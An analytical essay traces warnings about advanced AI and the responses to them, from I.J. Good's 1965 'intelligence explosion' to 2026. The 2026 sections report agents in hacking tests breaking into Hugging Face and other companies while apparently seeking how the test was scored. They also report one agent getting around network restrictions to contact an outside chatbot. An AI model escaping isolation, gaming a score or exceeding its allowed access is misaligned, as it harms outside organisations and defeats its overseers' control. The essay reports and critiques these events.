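In 1965 Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the "last invention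 that man need ever make". The page omits the end of his sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. A government that followed his advice would have tried to build one sooner. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good had changed his mind by 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

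He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before the century ended. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects predictions about superintelligence, lists this one as failed. The failure shows that limits on computers in 1965 would have been far too early, but it doesn't affect his condition about control, which has no date. By his forecast, researchers had 35 years to work on control, and a small research programme would have cost a few salaries. The work might have been wasted, though, since methods for controlling the programs of 1965 might not have suited today's neural networks.

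### The panel of 2008–09

AI researchers first examined these warnings as a profession in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng and Etzioni, who later became sceptics. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975.

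*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Unlike recombinant DNA in 1975, AI had progressed gradually, and the alarm about it came mainly from novelists, film-makers and futurists. AI researchers openly called their field "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Selman, who co-chaired the panel, recalled in undated slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the members saw "no high urgency for immediate action" and found the outside warnings too alarmist.

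They nevertheless recommended research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and on passing control smoothly between machines and people. They also expected that criminals and hostile governments would one day use AI in malicious software. They knew of no such case but wanted work on defences to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

This advice was sensible and easy to follow, and the panel was right not to ask for limits on systems that could barely recognise common objects. Members had weaker grounds for wanting to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. They had judged future progress largely by past progress, and some of them thought that researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion properly. According to Selman's slides, many researchers had changed their minds within about five years because machines were at last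 learning to recognise images and speech. Hardly anyone had predicted this improvement, which came from neural networks, an approach many in the field had abandoned.

A comment published with the 2012 reprint of *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* argued that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more people would become involved over time. The same hope lay behind much of this waiting, and to some extent more people did become involved. Horvitz (2014) traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which commissions regular reports on AI and its effects, back to the panel. The study provides some of the long-term monitoring that Collingridge recommended, but it has no power to act on its findings.

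Selman also explains in his slides why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists. Recombinant DNA experiments put people at immediate risk, and sealed laboratories reduced that risk considerably. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because self-driving cars and other useful systems also need them.

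### The two statements of 2023

By 2023 the technology that people were warning about was in public use. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of more powerful systems. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

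The second statement, a single sentence published on 30 May, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have made little difference to its plans. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Governments reacted faster than they had to any earlier warning about AI. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January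 2025.

The case for a pause in 2023 was weak in one respect. The March letter described a task for the six-month pause but no test result that would end or extend it, and nobody could have used the time to study the systems of 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo's verdict that the call was premature came only a month before the breach of Hugging Face. The letter's request for independently audited safety rules looks better in hindsight, since they would have been useful whichever models came next. Companies could have accepted such rules in 2023 without stopping any research.

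The May statement is harder to assess because it proposed no specific action. People who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, but nobody could later establish whether the signatories had kept to it.

### Breaches during tests in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack.

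In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, or 29 working weeks, while the attack was over in about three days. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any moment, but it did not know there was a reason to. Wiener had compared this condition to ataxia.

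METR also concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored. This too resembles Wiener's warning, because the agents damaged a real company while pursuing something that mattered only within the test.

Other developers then disclosed similar cases, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company after an outside testing firm misconfigured an experiment. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Later that month the research group Transluce reported attempts against a Canadian government website, but could not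 confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Some of these intrusions had gone unreported for months. The companies had records of their own tests, but Anthropic searched its records only after the news about OpenAI. A breach can be evidence of a larger danger, though it is not strictly an early warning because the harm has already happened. In this case, anyone with access to the records could have found the evidence some time earlier.

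### Pauses, a letter, an essay and an accord

The companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

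These measures did not end the problem. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. At the end of September it also delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

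Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter may inform outside institutions about dangers that only insiders see, but it cannot bind the employees' companies.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same.

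On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It came three and a half years after the open letter asked for independent audits.

### Anthropic's delay

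As a further step, Amodei announced in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay did not affect models already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which most other reports do not mention.

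Unlike the British government in the early years of BSE, Anthropic gave people specific work to do during its delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already moved, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

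Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This is one of the few precautions developers have taken against the process that Good described in 1965. Two weeks is short, but it gives people some time to examine a model before it influences its successors.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese developer. How much ground Anthropic would lose depends on whether its American rivals slow down too, as Amodei wants them to.

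He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### What companies chose and what they have to do

OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily, and they alone decide when to end their pauses. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will judge its own progress, as OpenAI did when it declared its safeguards for Astra sufficient. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so this delay goes beyond what it had promised, but it gives no assurance about the next model.

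Companies cannot drop legal duties in this way, such as the incident reports required by California's Senate Bill 53. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. As passed, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover from August 2026. Reporting duties matter because a company may otherwise stay silent until a journalist asks, as Google did. But neither law requires a developer to stop training a model after a breach, and a government can withdraw a duty, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order.

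In his second essay, Amodei called for laws that would make some of these choices legal duties. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before they trained it or used it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. Regulators could block its release or forbid the company to use it internally. He also proposed embedded evaluators, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to control the pace of development. None of these proposals was law when he wrote the essay.

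The table lists each warning with an early or notable response to it. The warning did not necessarily cause the response, and someone else might reasonably choose a different response for several rows.

| Warning | Date | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: machines may surpass people | 1951 | AAAI panel on long-term futures | 57 years |
| Wiener: machines may act too fast to correct, even in nuclear war | 1960 | US and China affirm human control of nuclear weapons | 64 years |
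| Good: machines may improve themselves beyond control | 1965 | AAAI panel reviews the idea; Anthropic's 14-day wait | 43 years; 61 years |
| AAAI panel: criminals may use AI to attack computers | 2009 | OpenAI's first framework for testing such abilities | 14 years |
| Open letter: pause training for six months | March 2023 | OpenAI pauses part of its training | 3 years 5 months |
| Statement on extinction | May 2023 | Voluntary commitments at the White House | 2 months |
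| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its training | 5 weeks |
| Amodei's first essay | September 2026 | White House accord | 17 days |

Recent warnings got responses sooner mainly because they concerned systems that already existed. Most of the quick responses are also voluntary, since a company can make a promise much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

### Whether anyone heeded the warnings

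People who favour learning by use can point to 2026 as a success. Nobody had discovered by argument alone how hundreds of agents would behave together in a badly isolated test. Once one company found out, others searched their own records, and four leading developers had disclosed breaches within nine weeks. The reported damage was limited, and no injuries were reported. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their riskiest work. The correction was fast and fairly open compared with the response to leaded petrol.

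Others reply that the companies acted only after they had harmed somebody else. The disclosures on KTVU's list cover eight outside organisations, assuming no duplicates, and none of them had agreed to take part in a trial. Hugging Face, the first known victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. If it had been less watchful, OpenAI would have learned its lesson later. OpenAI also needed a second, wider pause in September because it had not learned enough from the first.

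The second view is stronger on timing. Researchers had warned for years that capable systems might pursue a score in harmful ways, and a company did not need a breach to know it should check whether its tests were isolated. But the companies did change their conduct afterwards, which supports the first view.

The breaches also expose a gap in the usual argument for deferring deployment, which assumes that researchers can safely study a technology in a laboratory. These systems did their damage during tests, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have prevented none of it. Amodei's proposal to cover models that companies use internally addresses this problem.

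### Doubts about the alarm

Some people think the warnings have been wrong for too long to deserve this much attention. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* compares today's critics of AI to Wiener, whose prophecies, it says, did not come true. That is true so far of his forecast of mass unemployment in automated factories, but it is a less fair criticism of his argument about speed, in which he predicted what could happen once machines acted faster than people could follow, without giving a date.

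One could argue that the breaches call for better security and not for slower development of AI. Several developers attributed them to misconfigured tests, and companies have long connected software to the wrong network. This argument fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology, and better security would have prevented most of these cases. But a misconfigured test of ordinary software rarely ends with the software breaking into several companies, so the same careless mistake now does more harm.

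Another objection is that the alarm benefits the people who raise it. In October 2023 Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. Other critics of the 2023 letter, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought it advertised the power of AI and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing to workers and the public.

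Anthropic's delay gave new grounds for this suspicion. The company had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that the shares rose 8 per cent after the delay became known, a gain of roughly $100 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Investors may have concluded that the delay made an expensive accident less likely, or that a model dangerous enough to postpone must be very capable. Anthropic also faced criticism from the other side. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which had once been the company's closest ally.

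A company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do, so its motives do not settle whether the danger is real, though they do affect how far others should rely on its judgment. Amodei has asked for regulators who could forbid Anthropic to train or use a model, which a company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to want. But mandatory tests and audits would also favour established companies such as Anthropic over small competitors. Anthropic could make its caution easier to trust by stating publicly, before January, what results it would need to see before it began training.
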